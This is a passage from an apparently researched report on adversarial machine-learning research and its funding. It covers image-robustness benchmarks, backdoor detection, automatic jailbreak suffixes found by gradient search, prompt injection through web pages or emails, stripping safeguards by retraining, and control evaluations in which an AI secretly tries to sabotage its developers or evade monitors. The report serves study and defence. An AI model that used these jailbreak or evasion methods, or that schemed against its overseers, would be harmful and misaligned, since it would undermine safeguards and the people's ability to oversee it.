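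The other kind of detector analyzes the model's parameters directly. It learns statistical differences between clean and tampered models from many examples of each, and can then classify a new model quickly without running a search. Such detectors did well in many rounds, but IARPA's test design helped them because the practice models had the same structure as the test models and their backdoors came from the same process. A buyer with one suspicious model from an unknown supplier has no such collection to learn from, and a detector that has learned one family of backdoors may miss another. The results are therefore good evidence that detection is possible in familiar cases, but weak evidence that it would work against an attacker who designs a backdoor to avoid it.

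### How few companies were prepared

In 2020 Ram Shankar Siva Kumar and colleagues at Microsoft published interviews with 28 organisations, including large companies, smaller firms and government bodies. They spoke both to people who built machine-learning systems and to the security staff who would have to protect them. Interviewees at 25 of the 28 organisations said they lacked the right tools to secure these systems.

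They worried most about poisoning attacks, which had been studied much less than small changes to images. Many security staff assumed that popular machine-learning libraries protected them, but the standard versions did nothing to stop the attacks in the research literature. Developers of ordinary software have long had rules for writing safe code, lists of known flaws and plans for responding to a break-in, and Kumar and colleagues wanted the same for machine learning. GARD's testing tools came closer to meeting that need, which higher robust accuracy would not have met.

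The sample was small and not random, so the figure of 25 out of 28 can't be generalized to industry as a whole. A lack of tools also does not prove that companies were careless. Real attackers mostly relied on simple tricks, so a security department with a limited budget could reasonably deal with stolen passwords first. Draper had also found few recorded attacks on AI systems.

A later survey of 271 practitioners, *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, compared the six most studied types of attack with the way companies actually used AI. Every type could apply to some real system, but researchers often assumed the attacker had access to information that outsiders rarely have. That assumption is sensible for testing a defence, but a company deciding what to spend needs to know how likely an attack is, and it can learn almost nothing about that from white-box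 robust accuracy on CIFAR-10.

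## The loss of interest in image robustness after 2020

The number of adversarial robustness papers rose steeply after 2020, in the same years that GARD and Open Philanthropy spent most of their money on the subject. The common claim that research declined in this period is better supported for image robustness, which lost attention to work on language models. Its main benchmark has had no new record since 2024, and several of its best-known researchers have moved to other subjects.

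### The number of papers

In November 2019 Carlini said his list of papers on adversarial examples had more than 1,000 entries. By early 2022 Croce and colleagues had cited the list in their notes to RobustBench, giving a figure of more than 3,000. It had 13,697 entries when Carlini stopped updating it in September 2025, according to Waseda University's *New pages*.

These totals imply about 900 new papers a year in 2020 and 2021, and about 3,000 a year from 2022 to 2025. The actual acceleration was probably smaller, because both early totals are round minimums and the second may already have been out of date. Lorenz (2024), who keeps a similar list, also describes a "rapid increase in publications each year".

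A group at Waseda University has continued Carlini's list and counted 2,806 papers between 15 September 2025 and 1 September 2026, or about 2,900 a year. July had 220 papers and August 226, slightly below the earlier average of about 250 a month. Growth seems to have levelled off, but the change of method makes this hard to judge.

A program now picks the papers. It weighs the words in each paper by how unusual they are and turns the result into a probability that the paper belongs on Carlini's list. The Waseda page shows every paper that scores at least 40%. In testing, a paper from the original list outscored a paper from outside it 99.8% of the time. Relevant papers are rare, though, so even a small error rate can add many wrong ones. If the program screened 20,000 papers a month and wrongly accepted 0.3% of them, it would add 60 irrelevant papers, more than a quarter of the August total.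 The August list contains some odd entries, including one about a processor flaw and one about a game-theory model of defence.

The total also depends on the 40% cut-off. Of the 226 August papers, 55 scored below 50%. If the scores are accurate probabilities, only about 150 of the 226 belong on the list, and an unknown number of papers below the cut-off should also be on it. The continuation is therefore weak evidence that growth has stopped, and it is not good evidence that output has fallen.

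The field's share of machine-learning papers is harder to estimate, but it may have held steady or risen between 2020 and 2025 because the list grew so fast. If the total has since levelled off, the share is now falling, because machine learning as a whole is still growing.

### What the papers are about

The total hides a large change of subject. The titles of the August 2026 papers suggest this split:

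| Subject | Papers | Share | Scored 90% or more | Scored below 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images and video | 36 | 16% | 13 | 4 |
| Language models, text and AI agents | 90 | 40% | 3 | 32 |
| Models that combine images and language | 25 | 11% | 6 | 1 |
| Other or unclear | 75 | 33% | 18 | 18 |

The last group includes work on malware, network intrusion, sound and pure theory. It also includes about 20 papers on general methods, such as new kinds of adversarial training, whose titles name no type of data. If all of these general papers used images, the image share would rise to about a quarter. Several other titles could fit more than one group, so the shares are approximate.

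Language papers tend to get low scores, probably because the program was trained on a list that includes many years of image research. A slightly higher cut-off would remove many language papers but very few image papers, so the image count is more reliable than the language count.

At August's rate, researchers would publish 430 to 670 image papers a year. The whole list grew by roughly 900 papers a year in 2020 and 2021, when most of the work was on images. Output on images has probably fallen, but these figures are too rough to rule out no change.

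The image research that remains is also more practical. More than half of the 36 titles name a particular use, such as face recognition, aerial photography, chest X-rays or thermal cameras that detect people. One paper is about clothing with a pattern that hides the wearer from a person detector. Such work is closer to what Gilmer and colleagues asked for in 2018 than another defence for CIFAR-10 would be.

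### Thirteen more broken defences

In February 2020, about two months after GARD's planned start, *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini et al., 2020) reported breaking 13 defences published at ICLR, ICML or NeurIPS, the three leading machine-learning conferences. The four researchers chose defences that illustrated different ideas and published the results for every one they picked.

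Testing had improved a good deal since 2017, when hardly any defences faced an attack designed against them. A third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. But many researchers reused an adaptive attack that had broken some earlier defence, without changing it to suit their own.

One of the 13, called k-winners-take-all, changed how values pass through a network. Each layer kept only its k largest values and set the rest to zero:

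$$\phi_k(y)_j=\begin{cases}y_j & \text{if } y_j \text{ is among the } k \text{ largest elements of } y\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

A tiny change to a picture can alter which values are the largest, so the network's output jumps and the gradient becomes useless, as the defence's inventors intended. But an attacker can work without the gradient by trying many small changes and watching how the model's scores respond. RobustBench lists one model with this defence at 18.5% accuracy under its standard attacks and 7.4% under stronger ones. For a different model, it cites the 2020 study's figure of 0.16%.

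Other defences had looked strong because the attacks used to test them maximised the wrong measure of success. If that measure doesn't match the model's actual mistakes, even a perfect search can fail. Several teams had also combined their defence with adversarial training and claimed that the two together were stronger. But a model trained against a weak attack doesn't learn to resist a strong one, and Tramèr and colleagues found that many such combinations were less robust than adversarial training alone.

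The four researchers needed no new techniques, and their attacks were simpler than those in the original papers. DARPA's ban on inventing attacks in GARD therefore did less harm than it might have, because the published techniques were good enough to expose bad defences. However, the researchers also concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, which limits what DARPA's Armory testbed can do.

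In *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, Carlini (2020) wrote that he had expected the answer to be "undeniably". Ten of the 13 papers had made a serious attempt at an adaptive attack, but their defences failed in much the same way as those of 2018. Many had only made the gradient hard to follow, despite long arguments to the contrary in the papers.

Carlini blamed the conferences as well as the researchers. Each of the three conferences had recently received 50 to 100 defence papers, too many for the few reviewers who knew how to test a defence. A researcher who has spent six months on a defence has little reason to break it, since a failed defence is hard to publish. He thought reviewers made this worse by rejecting papers with modest claims, such as a defence against one restricted kind of attacker.

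Standards rose afterwards. *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024) credits the 2020 study with greatly reducing the number of poor defences that get attention, and adds that the higher standards showed how hard it is to find a general defence that works. Some of the apparent slowdown after 2020 is therefore an improvement, because researchers were no longer reporting large gains that disappeared a few months later.

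### The CIFAR-10 record

RobustBench gives the clearest view of real progress. It tests each model with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, and also records the result of any stronger attack. It generally excludes defences that make random changes, run an internal search or have no useful gradient, because such defences had seemed more robust in earlier tests than they were. As a result, it mostly compares versions of adversarial training.

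The table shows the record for CIFAR-10 at a perturbation bound of 8/255 and the number of defended models on the leaderboard from each year. Models are listed by year of publication, so some of the work is up to a year or so older.

| Year | Defended models | Record at end of year | Source of the new record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 1 | 44.04% | Adversarial training by Mądry and colleagues |
| 2019 | 18 | 59.53% | 500,000 extra photographs |
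| 2020 | 25 | 65.87% | A larger network and better training, with extra photographs |
| 2021 | 23 | 66.56% | New ways of varying the training pictures |
| 2022 | 17 | 66.56% | No new record |
| 2023 | 4 | 71.07% | 50 million synthetic pictures |
| 2024 | 10 | 73.71% | 300 million synthetic pictures and a larger network |
| 2025 | 0 | 73.71% | No new record |
| 2026, to July | 0 | 73.71% | No new record |

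Nearly three-quarters of the improvement since 2018 had come by October 2020. The record then rose by less than one point until 2023, although researchers kept adding many models.

Extra data made the biggest difference. The team that set the 2020 record also trained the same large network without extra photographs, and it scored 57.14%, almost nine points below the record. Their smaller network, trained with the extra photographs, scored 62.76%, so the larger network added about three points. The smaller network had the same design as the 2019 record holder but scored three points higher because it was trained better.

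Researchers later replaced the extra photographs with pictures from image generators, which can produce as many as a team can train on. Better generators mattered more than larger collections. A large network trained on 100 million synthetic pictures in 2021 reached 66.10%, while one of the same design trained on 50 million better ones in 2023 reached 70.69%. A change to the network's design then added only 0.38 points.

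Accuracy on unaltered pictures improved too. In the RobustBench test, Mądry's model classified 87.14% of them correctly, and the 2024 record holder classified 93.68% correctly, close to the 94.78% of an ordinary network. Using a robust model therefore meant losing much less accuracy on unaltered pictures than before.

### What more computing power could buy

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) set that year's record in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, while investigating why the problem was still unsolved. They worked at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, part of the US Department of Energy, and the laboratory's own research programme funded them. They acknowledge no money from GARD or Open Philanthropy.

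They trained eight sizes of network, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on synthetic collections of between 5 million and 100 million pictures. Then they fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's error from its size and the amount of training data. With perfect synthetic pictures it has this form:

$$L(N,D)=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E$$

L is the loss, which here combines errors on clean and attacked pictures. N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training pictures, and the other letters are constants the researchers estimated from their experiments. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, and E is the loss that remains however large they get. Lower-quality pictures increase both B and E, so adding more of them helps less and the loss levels off at a higher value.

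Training takes about 7,822 × N × D arithmetic operations, where N is the size of the network and D is the size of the dataset. This includes a ten-step attack on every picture, which makes each update take about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. With good synthetic data, it is best to increase N and D at nearly the same rate as computation grows. Ten times as much computation is best spent on a network about three times as large and a dataset just over three times as large.

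Earlier teams had used networks too big for their data. With the same computing budget as the 2023 model that scored 70.69%, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network less than a third as large and got 71.59%. If they used each of the 300 million synthetic pictures once in training, the formula gives about 2 × 10²⁰ operations. The record model scored 2.1 points higher but needed more than 10²¹ operations, at least five times as many.

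The scaling law predicts that robust accuracy will rise more and more slowly from there and level off near 90%. Reaching human level would take about 10³⁰ operations, even with unlimited perfect data. That is roughly a billion times what the record model used, and it would occupy 25,000 of the best chips of 2024 for about 3,000 years. This prediction goes far beyond the experiments and could easily be wrong by a large factor, but no plausible correction would make the goal feasible with the methods of the time.

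To learn why the curve levelled off below 100%, the researchers looked at the 2,629 attacked pictures that their best model got wrong. Three people and GPT-4 tried to label them. The people averaged about 64% correct, roughly 25 points lower than on the same pictures before the attack. Some attacks had turned the picture into a convincing image of something else. The researchers judged 727 of the pictures invalid because the original label no longer fitted.

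If people got all the other test images right, they would score 90.46% overall, close to the predicted limit. This undermines the main advantage of a tight perturbation bound, because an attack at 8/255 on such small images sometimes changes the correct answer. However, the human test was very small, and all three participants belonged to the research team.

Bad labels explain only part of the gap, because the record model still makes many mistakes on pictures that people can recognise. Without the 727 invalid pictures, its score rises from 73.71% to 79.49%, while the estimated human score rises to 96.46%.

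### No new record since 2024

Within months, MeanSparse appeared to beat the record by raising the Livermore model's AutoAttack score to 75.28%. The method removes small variations from the values inside a trained model. But RobustBench ranks it second, because the smooth-approximation technique that Athalye, Carlini and Wagner had used in 2018 lowers its score to 73.10%.

*VanillaBench*, published in July 2026, uses only the AutoAttack score, so it still calls MeanSparse the most robust CIFAR-10 model. It also notes that the newest model on RobustBench dates from 2024. On CIFAR-100, a similar test with 100 categories, a 2023 model still ranks first on RobustBench, at 42.66%.

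The CIFAR-10 leaderboard had 94 defended models in early 2024, when the copy preserved in *Initial Query* on Carlini's website was made. The leaderboard has since gained only four models, from two papers published in 2024. This may partly reflect its maintainers' loss of interest, since researchers can publish a model without anyone adding it to the list. But a new record would have been easy to notice, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) still ranks the Livermore model first.

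Some scientists have kept working on the original puzzle of adversarial examples. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) acknowledges support from Schmidt Sciences and from the Simons Foundation, through a collaboration on the physics of learning. Such funders can support a question for its scientific interest, even when nobody expects a useful defence soon.

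Leading researchers, including Mądry, Tsipras and Santurkar, have mostly moved towards language models. Carlini's move was less complete. ML Anthology's *Carlini, Nicholas* lists a 2025 paper on toxic language from language models and another on cheating in the public votes that rank AI systems. But two others from that year continue his earlier work. One found that small changes to pictures can't reliably protect artists from image generators, and the other tests whether AI systems can automate part of that work by breaking published defences on their own.

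### Why interest moved

The technical plateau best fits the dates as the initial cause. Progress on CIFAR-10 nearly stopped after October 2020, and the number of new models on the leaderboard fell from 25 in 2020 to 23 in 2021 and 17 in 2022. ChatGPT came out at the end of 2022, too late to have started this decline. The 2020 study had also made it harder to publish a clever new defence, which left adversarial training as almost the only method that reliably worked.

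Better synthetic images raised the record by about seven points in 2023 and 2024, so the plateau wasn't a hard limit. But those gains came mainly from more computing power and better image generators. A student looking for a new idea had less to contribute than in 2018, when a change to the training method could add several points.

Cost added to the loss of interest, especially at universities. By 2024, an attempt to set a robustness record required hundreds of millions of images and more than 10²¹ operations. Even for testing, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* used only a quarter of the images and cut the attack from 100 steps to 40, citing limited computing resources. But cost can't be the whole explanation, because small models were still cheap to train and most papers don't need to set a record. Researchers also moved to language models, which can be expensive to work on too.

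Doubts about real attackers explain the timing even less well. Gilmer and colleagues published their criticism in July 2018, and the subject then grew for at least two years. The doubts probably mattered more once progress had slowed. In the RobustBench notes from early 2022, Croce and colleagues included a section on why robustness to small changes was "still interesting in 2021". They gave security as one reason among several. Most of the others were scientific or technical, such as making models easier to interpret or to adapt to new tasks.

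The same notes show why practical benefits were hard to promise. On 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with heavy artificial fog, an ordinary network classified 74.4% correctly, while three defended networks classified between 22.0% and 38.8% correctly. Adversarial training did help on average across many kinds of image damage, but a company that expected fog would have done better with an ordinary network.

Large pretrained models then gave researchers a more attractive subject. Millions of people were using chatbots, and jailbreaks worked on them without invisible changes to the input. A researcher could find a new weakness in a real product by typing prompts. The number of new models on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard fell to four in 2023, but Carlini's list kept growing quickly, so researchers had evidently not given up on attacks and defences. The titles from August 2026 show that many had moved to large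 pretrained models.

The failure to solve adversarial robustness on CIFAR-10 also influenced work on language models. Bartoldson and colleagues point out that researchers trying to protect language models had begun to discuss whether robustness might be impractical for such large systems, given how many resources it took to make a small image classifier even moderately robust.

Government money didn't prevent the move. GARD's contracts required every defence team to work on still images, and the programme continued until 2024, well after new entries to the leaderboard had started to fall. Open Philanthropy made most of its robustness grants in 2021, when the CIFAR-10 record rose by only 0.69 points. Both funders had decided to support the subject while it was progressing quickly, but much of their money reached researchers after progress had slowed.

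## 2023 to 2026: money moves to language models

In July 2023, eight months after ChatGPT came out, Zou, Wang and colleagues showed in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* that a computer could generate jailbreaks automatically. People had already been tricking chatbots with carefully written prompts, but this took ingenuity and the tricks often stopped working. The researchers used a program to search for a string of text that, when added to a forbidden request, made a model likely to comply. They ran the search on small open models, whose parameters anyone can download. The resulting strings also worked on commercial chatbots that the researchers couldn't see inside, with success rates of up to 84% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, 66% for Google's PaLM-2 and 2.1% for Anthropic's Claude.

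The attack drew on image research by using the gradient to guide its search and by relying on attacks transferring from one model to another, as Szegedy and colleagues had reported in 2013. Such methods had been hard to apply to text because an attacker can shift a pixel slightly but has to replace a whole word or word piece. Some earlier attempts at automatic searches on language models had not produced reliable results.

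Two of the six also came from image research. Zico Kolter had received one of Open Philanthropy's robustness grants in 2021, and Nicholas Carlini had spent years breaking defences for image models. Their skills now applied to products that millions of people used. They shared early results with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic before publishing.

The paper is a good marker of when the field changed subject, but funding had already begun to return. The National Science Foundation and Open Philanthropy had announced their joint programme on safe learning systems five months earlier. Funders later explained their increased spending mostly by pointing to AI's growing capabilities. Automatic jailbreaks gave them a concrete example of a problem they were already worried about.

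### A foundation publishes a list

Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) listed 21 topics, marked eight as favourites, and invited anyone to apply. In 2021 the foundation had mostly picked researchers it trusted and let them decide what to study. It now expected to spend about $40 million over five months, roughly six times the total of its 2021 robustness grants, and had more available if the applications were good enough. Grants would typically range from $50,000 to $5 million. Applicants had until 15 April to send a 300-word summary, and the foundation aimed to reply within two weeks.

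Adversarial machine learning came first on the list, with five topics, four of them favourites. None of the 21 topics was about image classifiers.

| Adversarial topic | What the foundation wanted | Favourite |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks and unintentional misalignment | Inputs that make an AI agent skilfully pursue a goal its developers tried to forbid | Yes |
| Control evaluations | Tests of whether safeguards would stop an AI that was secretly trying to sabotage its developers | Yes |
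| Backdoors | Backdoors that survive safety training, and ways to catch them | Yes |
| Alternatives to adversarial training | New ways to stop a model from breaking its rules even in the worst case | Yes |
| Robust unlearning | Ways to remove dangerous knowledge so thoroughly that someone with the model's parameters can't recover it | No |

In a control evaluation, a blue team designs a system that uses an AI to do valuable work under supervision. A red team decides how the AI behaves and tries to cause a specified harm before the blue team catches it. This lets researchers study experimentally a scenario that had long worried Open Philanthropy, in which a capable system might itself be the attacker.

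Open Philanthropy's guide for applicants, *TAIS RFP* (2025), shows that the foundation still cared more about accidents than about attackers. It preferred to study inputs that set off bad behaviour when nobody intended it. Prompts that ask for something harmful, including the jailbreaks that attracted most public attention, were eligible but interested it less. The foundation also wanted research on failures in which the model competently pursues a bad goal, because it expected ordinary mistakes and misunderstandings to become rarer as companies improved their models.

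Its view of adversarial training had hardened. For language models, Open Philanthropy wrote, the method "generalizes poorly and degrades general capabilities". Researchers had found both faults in image classifiers as well. One alternative it wanted to support was latent adversarial training, which attacks the model's internal activity instead of its input. In a simple form, the aim is

$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\ \max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\varepsilon}\ L(\theta;\ h_i+\delta_i;\ y_i)$$

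This is almost the formula that Mądry and colleagues used for images in 2017, except that hᵢ stands for the numbers inside the model as it processes example i, and yᵢ is the response it should give. The training searches for a small internal change δᵢ that would make the model misbehave, then adjusts the parameters θ so that the change no longer has that effect. Researchers don't have to find the prompt that would cause such a change, which is useful because they can't search all possible prompts.

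Choosing the perturbation bound, ε, is also a problem for this method, as it was for earlier ones. If ε is too small, the search misses internal states far from those seen in training, and those states may produce the rarest and worst behaviour. If ε is too large, the model learns to resist states that no real input could produce. The foundation invited researchers to replace the simple bound with one based on how a model's internal activity varies in practice.

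Open Philanthropy gave lower priority to research on telling backdoored models from clean ones because it considered the task too difficult. IARPA's TrojAI teams had worked on that task since 2019. The foundation preferred methods that detect a backdoor's trigger when it appears in use. This goal is more modest, but meeting it would still let an operator stop the model from acting.

### A billion dollars, mostly for other things

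The foundation's total spending on AI safety has since grown very quickly. In Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the renamed foundation reports these commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding, which means recruiting and training people for the field:

| Year | Commitments |
|---|---|
| 2024 | $168 million |
| 2025 | $351 million |
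| 2026 | Over $1 billion expected |

In August 2026, the foundation committed $352 million, about 53 times the value of its 2021 robustness grants, but these totals cover far more than robustness. The largest grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving that researches alignment, or how to make AI systems behave as people intend. The foundation's staff also recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a laboratory that pioneered work on AI control. Redwood's grant is closer to adversarial research because control evaluations depend on strong attacks.

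Coefficient Giving said it increased its funding mainly because AI that transforms society might arrive within a few years, and because it wanted organisations to be ready for a possible wave of money from new donors. Neither reason has much to do with jailbreaks, and research on attacks grew as part of a larger budget for AI safety. The size of that budget is therefore little evidence of how highly the foundation rates robustness compared with other subjects.

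The foundation also approves grants faster than it used to. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the staff member who investigated it. It approved one grant, $10 million for an institute to interest leading mathematicians in AI safety, 12 days after the first conversation.

University grants are larger than in 2021, though still small by these standards. According to the University of Waterloo's *Professors Pascal Poupart and Sriram Ganapathi awarded Coefficient Giving grant* (2025), the professors' team received $412,500 over two years to make AI agents safer and more reliable. That is about $206,000 a year, nearly twice the $110,000 a year of a typical robustness award in 2021. Schmidt Sciences, another foundation, has funded research on defending computer-operating agents against adversarial attacks, according to the grants website Granted. Such agents often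 work from screenshots, so an attacker may be able to attack them with altered images as well as text.

### British grants and pooled money

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, became a new source of grants in March 2025, when it opened a Challenge Fund for universities and non-profits in any country. It had been called the AI Safety Institute until that February. The UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund* linked the fund to public trust, faster adoption of AI and economic growth. DARPA had wanted GARD to protect systems from deception, while British ministers also hoped that safer systems would persuade more people to use AI.

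The institute has run or led three grant schemes relevant to the subject:

| Scheme | Total | Projects | Size of grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic Safety Grants | About £4 million | 20 | Up to £200,000 |
| Challenge Fund | £5 million | Not announced at the launch | £50,000 to £200,000 |
| Alignment Project, first round | £27 million | 60 | £450,000 on average |

The Challenge Fund is the closest of the three to traditional robustness research. The AI Security Institute's *Grants* lists attempts to bypass safeguards among the problems the fund was meant to address, and ResearchConnect's *AISI Challenge Fund* names safeguards as one of four priorities, alongside control, alignment and society's resilience. The Systemic Safety Grants are less closely related to that research. Cummings (2026), in *UK AI Security Institute Awards £4M Across 20 Systemic Safety Projects*, describes them as funding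 research on what happens when hospitals, power grids and other important services depend on AI.

The fund's terms are stricter than a foundation's. The AI Security Institute normally pays monthly in arrears, after researchers report on their milestones. It expects regular progress meetings, and applicants must propose research that wouldn't happen without the money. In return, researchers get help from the institute's staff, and their work may be used to test real models. This arrangement is closer to a DARPA contract than to the grant Percy Liang received in 2017, but applicants propose the project themselves, and the institute doesn't use a score like GARD's to decide whether it succeeded.

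The Alignment Project grew quickly, from over £15 million when it opened in August 2025 (Davidson, 2025, *Calls open for global AI alignment research initiative*) to £27 million awarded to 60 teams in eight countries by March 2026. It received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions, or over 13 for every award (Griffin, 2026, *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Teams*). Adversarial robustness is one of several topics it supports, along with mathematics, economics and cognitive science.

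AI companies helped pay for the government-led scheme. OpenAI contributed $7.5 million, about £5.6 million, and Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic also gave support, according to Granted (2026). The Canadian and Australian safety institutes joined as government partners. When robustness research focused on images, companies mostly funded it by employing the researchers. Paying into a scheme led by a government body gives outside researchers some distance from the companies whose models they may criticise.

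Companies have a smaller fund of their own. The Frontier Model Forum, the leading AI developers' industry body, reports in *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* that it gave more than $5 million to 11 grantees. One is building monitors to catch AI agents that scheme against their users, and another is working on detecting dangerous proteins. Only part of this money, like the British money, goes to adversarial robustness in the older sense.

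Funders also continued to offer prizes and bounties. In its 2025 call, Open Philanthropy pointed applicants to a British bounty programme for new evaluations and to SafeBench, a competition run by the Center for AI Safety. This non-profit had employed two of the researchers who developed the automatic jailbreaks.

### DARPA stays with cameras and vehicles

DARPA didn't follow the other funders in moving to language models. In March 2025 it announced SABER, its programme on attacks against military AI. When a prospective applicant asked whether language models were in scope, DARPA said no. It said the focus was on discriminative AI, meaning models that sort or label their inputs, such as object detectors, though experience of attacking language models probably had some relevance.

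GARD's contracts paid for defences and barred new attacks, whereas in *HR001125S0009 SABER* DARPA asks for tools to attack battlefield systems, including autonomous ground and air vehicles. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *How vulnerable is battlefield artificial intelligence (AI) to cyber and electronic warfare* (2025) lists poisoned data, physical patches and model stealing among the threats. DARPA also accepts attacks on the wider system, such as tampering with the computer environment in which a model runs. It had excluded both model stealing and this kind of ordinary cybersecurity from GARD.

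The reason for the change resembles the criticism that Gilmer and colleagues made in 2018. According to DARPA, most demonstrations had taken place in laboratories where researchers controlled the data and could see inside the model, so they might not show how well an attack would work in a real military operation. The armed forces already use cameras and sensors that an enemy would want to fool. The military therefore kept funding image robustness even after many academic researchers had left the field, but it now wanted to know how real systems fail.

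### When a product depends on robustness

Companies had shown little interest in buying image defences. Zou and colleagues wrote in 2023 that the best methods were "almost never used in practice" because they took too much computing power, reduced accuracy on ordinary inputs, and usually protected only against a narrow kind of attack. *Ares* (2022), a paper about software for testing attacks and defences, had said that the usual threat model did not convince people who build machine-learning systems. It quoted an earlier survey, probably Microsoft's interviews of 2020, in which organisations knew about adversarial examples but thought the subject "looks futuristic".

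By November 2026, a weak defence could delay a major product. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), called for slower AI development and described steps his company had already taken. Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models, its most capable ones, until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Amodei said the pause had delayed some launches, and he counted it among the company's "costly delays".

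In the same essay, Anthropic announced a separate decision to delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that no specific incident prompted this delay. Only the release pause depended directly on the quality of the filters.

A misuse classifier is a separate model that checks requests or answers and blocks dangerous ones. The people it is meant to stop choose their own words, so it faces the same kind of opponent as the spam filters that researchers were fooling in 2004. It also has to work in nearly every case. Suppose a filter misses a forbidden request with probability p each time, and someone makes n independent attempts. The chance that at least one gets through is

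$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If a filter stops 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting past it at least once. In practice, attackers can improve their odds by learning from each failure, while a company can close an account after a few suspicious requests. Making the filter stricter would also block more harmless requests, which annoys customers. A company that handles 100 million harmless requests a day and wrongly blocks 0.1% of them blocks 100,000 a day. It is unclear from Amodei's statement whether Anthropic's filters were letting too much through, blocking too much, or both.

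Filters avoid some of the faults that kept image defences out of products. A filter does not change the main model, although it requires some extra computation and blocks some legitimate requests. The developer can also update the filter when a new jailbreak appears, without retraining the main model.

Attacks on language models can also have more serious consequences. A general-purpose chatbot may be able to help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, and a jailbreak one person finds can spread to every other user within hours. The company then has to answer to governments, customers and the public for how people misuse its product.

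Anthropic has reassigned staff as well as changing release dates. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company transferred dozens of technical staff, mostly from teams that train and run its models, to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. It was also moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. Only some of them will work on robustness, but no foundation could redirect so many skilled people so quickly.

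Amodei's account is evidence of what Anthropic considers worth announcing, and the company had reasons to look careful. Its shares had begun trading 11 days earlier, and a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had recently declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI laboratory. The shares rose about 7% after the announcement, according to Nolan, but this doesn't prove that investors reward caution, because rumours of a major breakthrough at the company had spread over the same weekend. Still, a delayed launch is stronger evidence of demand for robustness than anything from the image years, when companies could ignore robustness and still sell their products.

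Commercial demand is mainly for filters that protect a company's own products, and companies have reasons to keep the details of those filters secret. For its topic on alternatives to adversarial training, Open Philanthropy instead required methods that make a single model safer. It excluded systems that put filters or monitors around the model, though it hoped to fund some work on monitors under the topic of control evaluations. It reasoned that monitors have defects too, and that a clever attacker or the model itself might find ways to evade them. Foundation money can therefore support research that a company might postpone to meet a launch date.

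### Harder to define, solve and measure

Some of the field's most experienced researchers doubt that the new work is making progress. "Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress", a position paper by Javier Rando, Zhang, Carlini and Florian Tramèr (2025), appeared at a leading machine-learning conference in 2026. Carlini and Tramèr had helped to break 13 image defences in 2020. Carlini and Rando now work at Anthropic, so the criticism comes partly from inside a company that depends on adversarial defences.

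They argue first that nobody has defined the problem properly. In image research, an attack succeeded if it produced any wrong label within the perturbation bound. A successful jailbreak makes a model produce something "harmful", a word with no formal definition. Jailbreaks also have no natural perturbation bound, because some answers should never appear whatever the user types. Without any limit, even asking a model to repeat a harmful passage could count as an attack, though the user learns nothing new.

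Attackers may also have more power than before. Someone who downloads an open model can retrain it to remove its safeguards, and a language model without them is still useful to the attacker. The same attack would have been pointless on an image classifier, since anyone can retrain a classifier to be useless. To test a defence against retraining, researchers have to search the space of the model's parameters, which can have 1,000 times as many dimensions as its input.

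The second difficulty is finding the worst-case attack. With images, researchers could use gradients to find attacks stronger than any a person would design. With text, according to Rando and colleagues, people using role-play, long conversations and persuasion still found better attacks than automatic methods did. This weakens adversarial training, because developers train mainly against the attacks they already know.

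Measurement has become less reliable as well. Researchers often use another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful. Many of these judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even if it contains nothing dangerous. Attackers can fool the judge too. A defence whose filter resembles the judge can score almost perfectly while missing the same cases the judge misses. A model that refuses every request would look completely safe, so researchers also have to measure usefulness, which has no single test.

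Rando and colleagues cite the 2023 jailbreak paper as an example of early work that measured success by matching set phrases in a model's answers, a method they call crude. Carlini worked on both papers. Because of this method, the reported success rates of up to 84% are best read as evidence that the attack transferred well, and only as a rough guide to how often it produced usable information.

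Their case is stronger for some problems than for others. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read, such as a web page or an email. Success can be clear, because the agent either sends the attacker's message or doesn't, but building a realistic test environment is difficult. Backdoors are harder to study, since a proper experiment may require training a large model from scratch at a cost of millions of dollars, which few university grants could cover.

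Rando and colleagues also consider the objection that the problems look harder because researchers have finally stopped working on toy versions of them. Gilmer and colleagues had asked for exactly this in 2018. It is a good argument for studying the new problems, but it doesn't help anyone measure whether the new defences work.

Another objection is that jailbreaks may be easier to prevent than image attacks. An image classifier has to apply the label "guacamole" to pictures of guacamole but never to pictures of cats, while a chatbot only has to refuse to give anyone instructions for explosives. The four researchers reply that even this rule is hard to state precisely, because a user can split a dangerous question into several innocent ones.

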